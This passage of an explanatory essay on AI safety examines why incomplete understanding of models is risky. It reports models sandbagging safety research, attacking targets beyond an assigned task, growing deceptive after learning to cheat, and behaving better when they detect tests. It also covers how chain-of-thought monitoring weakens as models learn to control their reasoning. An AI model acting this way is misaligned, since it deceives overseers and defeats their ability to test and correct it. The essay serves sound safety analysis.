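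Gurnee and colleagues don't know when the workspace emerges in pretraining, whether it emerges suddenly, or how it changes with model size. Other researchers could investigate this using checkpoints saved during the training of open models such as OLMo-3-7B. If two-step reasoning improved just as the workspace formed in models of several sizes, and removing the workspace eliminated that reasoning, the workspace would help explain the growth of an ability, as induction heads did.

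Even that would not explain why training with more compute or better text produces such a structure. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and their proposed theory of training to physics, and expect each to help the other. Interpretability could identify the circuits behind an ability, and a theory of training could then explain why they form. The theories of scaling predict average loss and the tracing methods describe individual answers, but no one has connected the two for a large model.

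## Why incomplete understanding is a safety concern

Researchers can forecast a model's average loss and trace how it reached some of its answers, but they can't derive its behaviour from its training. Developers learn most of what they know about a new model by trying it out. Some researchers consider this dangerous, and their argument has five premises:

1. Training gives models abilities and habits that nobody specified.
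2. Tests reveal only what someone thought to test.
3. A model may behave differently in a test than in use.
4. Researchers can't yet establish that a model is safe by examining its internals or reading its reasoning.
5. Models are improving faster than researchers are closing these gaps.

If all five premises are true, a developer could release a dangerous model while believing it to be safe, even if the model has no bad intentions. Some premises have much better evidence than others.

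### Abilities and habits that nobody specified

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that it had not explicitly trained the model's computer security abilities and that they resulted from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, turned known faults in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

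The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level security challenges. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

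The rise from 2 working attacks to 181 looks much larger than the rise from 16 steps to 22, but all-or-nothing scoring probably explains some of the difference. The evidence that nobody specified these abilities is also stronger than the evidence that nobody could have foreseen them. Anthropic trained the model heavily in programming, and finding a fault takes much the same knowledge whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. A security expert might have predicted the direction of the change, though probably not its size or timing.

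Training can also change how a model behaves in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone didn't cause it.

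OpenAI researchers later linked the effect to an internal feature associated with immoral characters in the pretraining text, and found they could reverse it with a few hundred harmless examples. It is encouraging that researchers explained and repaired the problem within months, but they had to discover it first. Although developers have no reason to train on deliberately harmful code, reinforcement learning can reward bad conduct by accident. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive elsewhere.

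### What tests can miss

Even a behaviour that testers are looking for may be too rare to find. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 uses. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has only a 10% chance of seeing it, but after 100 million uses it will have happened about 1,000 times. If n independent tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

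More tests may not reveal a behaviour that nobody has imagined. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers noticed the model doing poor work on safety research and only then built a test for it. The model met about 10% of the test's hidden criteria when a task was framed as safety research and 16% when a matched task was framed as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour, and OpenAI has no evidence that the model was acting strategically.

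Good testers anticipate some unwanted behaviour. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra security tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether it would attack targets outside its assigned task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning often acknowledged the task's limits before it went beyond them. When AISI told it that anything not listed was out of scope, the rate fell substantially. Testing therefore revealed a problem and a partial remedy without anyone knowing how the model's internals had produced the behaviour.

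Simulation matters because testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Testers usually assume that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

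In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often included the possibility that they were being tested, and experiments showed that this belief itself reduced covert actions. Apollo and OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

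Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and 0.5% of those it classifies as tests. If it never classifies real use as a test, its true rate of misbehaviour is 10%, but an evaluation in which it recognised every test would measure about 0.5%.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour the tester measures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

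A developer comparing three versions of this model would see misbehaviour fall by almost 90%, even though only the model's skill at recognising tests had changed.

Real models may not show such a large gap, and researchers have few measurements of it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses included suspicions of being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal features connected with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This is one way interpretability already helps with testing.

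Newer models seem to be more aware that they are being tested. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He suspects this awareness explains why OpenAI found little progress in its own biology tests while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The two may simply have tested different skills. Either way, an outsider can't tell from these results how much the model knows about biology.

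Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real work. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. Astra may well have behaved better, and OpenAI considers it better aligned, but the number of warnings also depends on how much evidence the model leaves for a monitor to find.

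### What written reasoning reveals

Much of that evidence comes from the chain of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's main bet for checking how its models behave in new situations. If reinforcement learning rewards only the outcome, training gives the model no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its written reasoning, where a monitor can read it.

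OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring a model's chain of thought can work far better than watching only its actions and answers. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Pachocki and other researchers from several competing companies, warned that this opportunity might be fragile.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) describes tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as writing only in lowercase letters. The share of attempts in which current frontier models complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The same models complied much more often when such instructions applied to their final answers, at 38 to 69%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own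 reasoning*. The results are reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. But OpenAI did not know why the models had so little control over their reasoning or whether this would remain true.

Controllability had risen sharply by September. When the models wrote between 750 and 1,250 tokens of reasoning, it was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The March figures aren't directly comparable, because controllability falls as reasoning gets longer. In its safety document for Astra, quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model through its reasoning.

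OpenAI then looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), using controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning as indicators. Base models with lower perplexity could solve more problems without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

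Both indicators are imperfect. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. A high degree of control also doesn't show that a model intends to deceive anyone.

The explanations have also changed quickly. In the March study, reinforcement learning on mathematics had reduced one small model's controllability by more than a factor of ten, but by November such training was among the things that could raise controllability. In September, according to The Stack, OpenAI was confident that architectural changes had not caused Astra's decline. The November study found that some such changes do improve unwritten reasoning. These findings concern different models and measures, so they can all be correct. Still, someone who had relied on the March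 trend would have expected Astra to be easy to monitor.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information,

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning),

where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose that a model gives a safe answer half of the time and an unsafe one the other half. If a reader can always tell from the reasoning which is coming, the mutual information is 1 bit, and if the reasoning looks the same in both cases, it is 0. The extra training made reasoning easier to monitor in three test models that had become hard to monitor, and it also helped with models that had no such problem. It doesn't use a monitor's verdicts as a reward, so it avoids directly teaching a model to satisfy the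 monitor. It may work less well on a frontier model.

Developers could also accept higher costs in exchange for easier monitoring. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with long reasoning sometimes matched a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more compute, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

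There is strong evidence, at least for OpenAI's models, that written reasoning is becoming less reliable, and it has no established replacement. Researchers can't yet rely on a model's internals instead, because current tracing methods miss too much. OpenAI is working on monitors that read internal activity directly.

### Whether safety research can keep up

METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but there is no similar measure of how fast researchers are learning to test and monitor models. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment, measured in weeks of staff time, grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. That figure doesn't show how much the extra work achieved.

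Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training to new situations, and that one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he writes that AI could conceivably produce a burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects AI to speed up work on alignment and monitoring too, but probably not enough to make it safe to use all of those discoveries.

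His opinion carries some weight because he has seen the internal results and because it isn't obviously in OpenAI's interest to say that its safety methods are falling behind, but it is still a forecast. The premise that safety research will fall behind is the least certain of the five, since one good monitoring method could improve the outlook, as reasoning models did when they made chain-of-thought monitoring possible.

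### Didn't engineers make other technologies safe without a theory?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. Engineers made boilers and aircraft much safer without a complete theory, by testing them, investigating accidents and writing better rules. AI developers may not need a complete theory either. Anthropic learned from tests what Mythos Preview could do before any general release, and restricted access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

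The comparison supports careful testing, but some of the conditions that made testing work are weaker for AI. A model may behave differently when it is being tested, which a boiler doesn't do. Aspirin has been the same molecule since the 19th century, so doctors have had decades to learn its effects, while developers replace their best models every few months. Engineers also learned a great deal from boiler explosions, which killed thousands of people. Each explosion harmed only the people nearby, whereas a fault in a widely used model exists in every copy at once.

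How much incomplete understanding matters depends on the harm. If a model's mistakes are frequent, visible and limited, developers can correct them by trial and error, as other engineers have. Trial and error is much less suitable for a rare failure that nobody could undo.

### Smooth progress and slow adoption

Defenders need to know when a particular AI ability will arrive, which is much harder to forecast than a general index of AI progress. Some people find steady growth in such an index reassuring because it makes progress predictable, but a bank that has to repair its software before attackers get a tool like Mythos Preview gains little from knowing the average score across dozens of benchmarks.

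In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, by contrast, that AI's effects depend on how people adopt it, and that adoption takes much longer than invention. Organisations have to change how they work, and they adopt new tools slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which leaves time to find problems. They favour making society more resilient, for example through better computer security, over restricting the technology itself.

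Naam adds in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100, and that the gap is growing. Making up a factor of 100 takes between six and seven doublings, which would take a little over two years if the length of real tasks doubled every four months, or almost seven years if it doubled once a year. According to Naam, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

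These are good reasons to doubt forecasts of sudden and universal change, but they apply less well to misuse. A hospital needs a model that is right almost every time, while an attacker may be satisfied with one success in ten if attempts are cheap. Attackers also don't have to reorganise a company or satisfy a regulator, so slow adoption in ordinary business would not delay them. By November 2026, seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the freely available GLM 5.3 could produce working attacks on Firefox at low cost.

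AI developers are among the quickest to adopt their own models. If AI speeds up AI research, everyone else may have less time to adapt than the slow adoption of past technologies suggests. Naam's data, which come from AI companies, show that agents are still unreliable there.

### Could more understanding make things worse?

Better understanding can also help developers build more capable models. With Chinchilla's scaling law, companies could get more from the same compute. Pachocki notes that progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, made models follow people's wishes more closely and was essential to making the first AI assistants useful.

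Some kinds of understanding carry more risk than others. Developers can use a theory of scaling to plan larger models almost immediately, but it would be little help in determining whether a model is deceptive. A method for detecting evaluation awareness would help testers a great deal and do much less to improve a model's abilities. Interpretability falls somewhere between, because a researcher who knows how a model reasons may also see how to improve it. These differences are a reason to choose research topics carefully, and sometimes to share results with evaluators before publishing them, but they don't justify remaining ignorant, since developers are already making models more capable without much understanding.

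### Safety cases, outside evaluators and a slower pace

Several proposals would require developers to show that they understand enough before they continue. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that a model isn't capable of a certain attack, or that monitors would catch it in time. Someone else looks for flaws in the argument. Pachocki wants companies to build such cases for increasingly capable models, and to turn their voluntary commitments into widely mandated standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

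The strength of a safety case depends on its evidence. A claim that a model lacks an ability no longer supports the case once the model gains that ability. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, those cases get weaker even if the models behave no worse.

Outside evaluators could check the evidence. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for embedding them in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. But access alone doesn't inform the public, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. Europe already has a formal channel for some of this information. The 2025 position paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its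 work* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice turns this request into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

Amodei also called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate internationally. But Anthropic's share prospectus states that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz points out. Pachocki thinks that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

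He considers defence the best argument for going faster. If hostile or careless groups will soon have powerful models, others need good models to secure software and detect attacks. If only the most careful companies paused, defenders could be worse off. This is a serious objection to acting alone, but a weaker one to a limit that all the leading developers accept.

### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

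In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests how such a limit might work. Developers would agree on a limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, that none of them would go beyond until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit.

Perplexity has practical advantages as the basis for a limit. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers it to a limit on compute because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Developers can also use scaling laws to forecast the loss before an expensive training run, so an auditor could in principle object before the run begins. The November study found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down, so the limit would also apply to one of the things that make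 monitoring harder.

The main criticism of a perplexity limit is that it covers only pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters by comparing openly available reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same held at the frontier, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit (range 16 to 34). Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially because developers who couldn't lower their perplexity would put more effort into post-training and longer reasoning, which might make the slowdown smaller. More reinforcement learning could also increase models' control over their reasoning, which would undo some of the benefit for monitoring.

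Comparing companies is also difficult, though reporting bits per byte on shared test text would solve part of the problem. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. That is true but less relevant to a limit meant to track general ability. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether rivals, particularly Anthropic and the developers of open models, would accept a limit.

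Pachocki hasn't proposed a first limit or a date. The milestone is also hard to define, because developers would need a way to show that a new monitor works on models that may detect they are being tested. A limit could give them time to solve that problem, but if the agreed milestone were too easy, the limit would end before monitoring was reliable.
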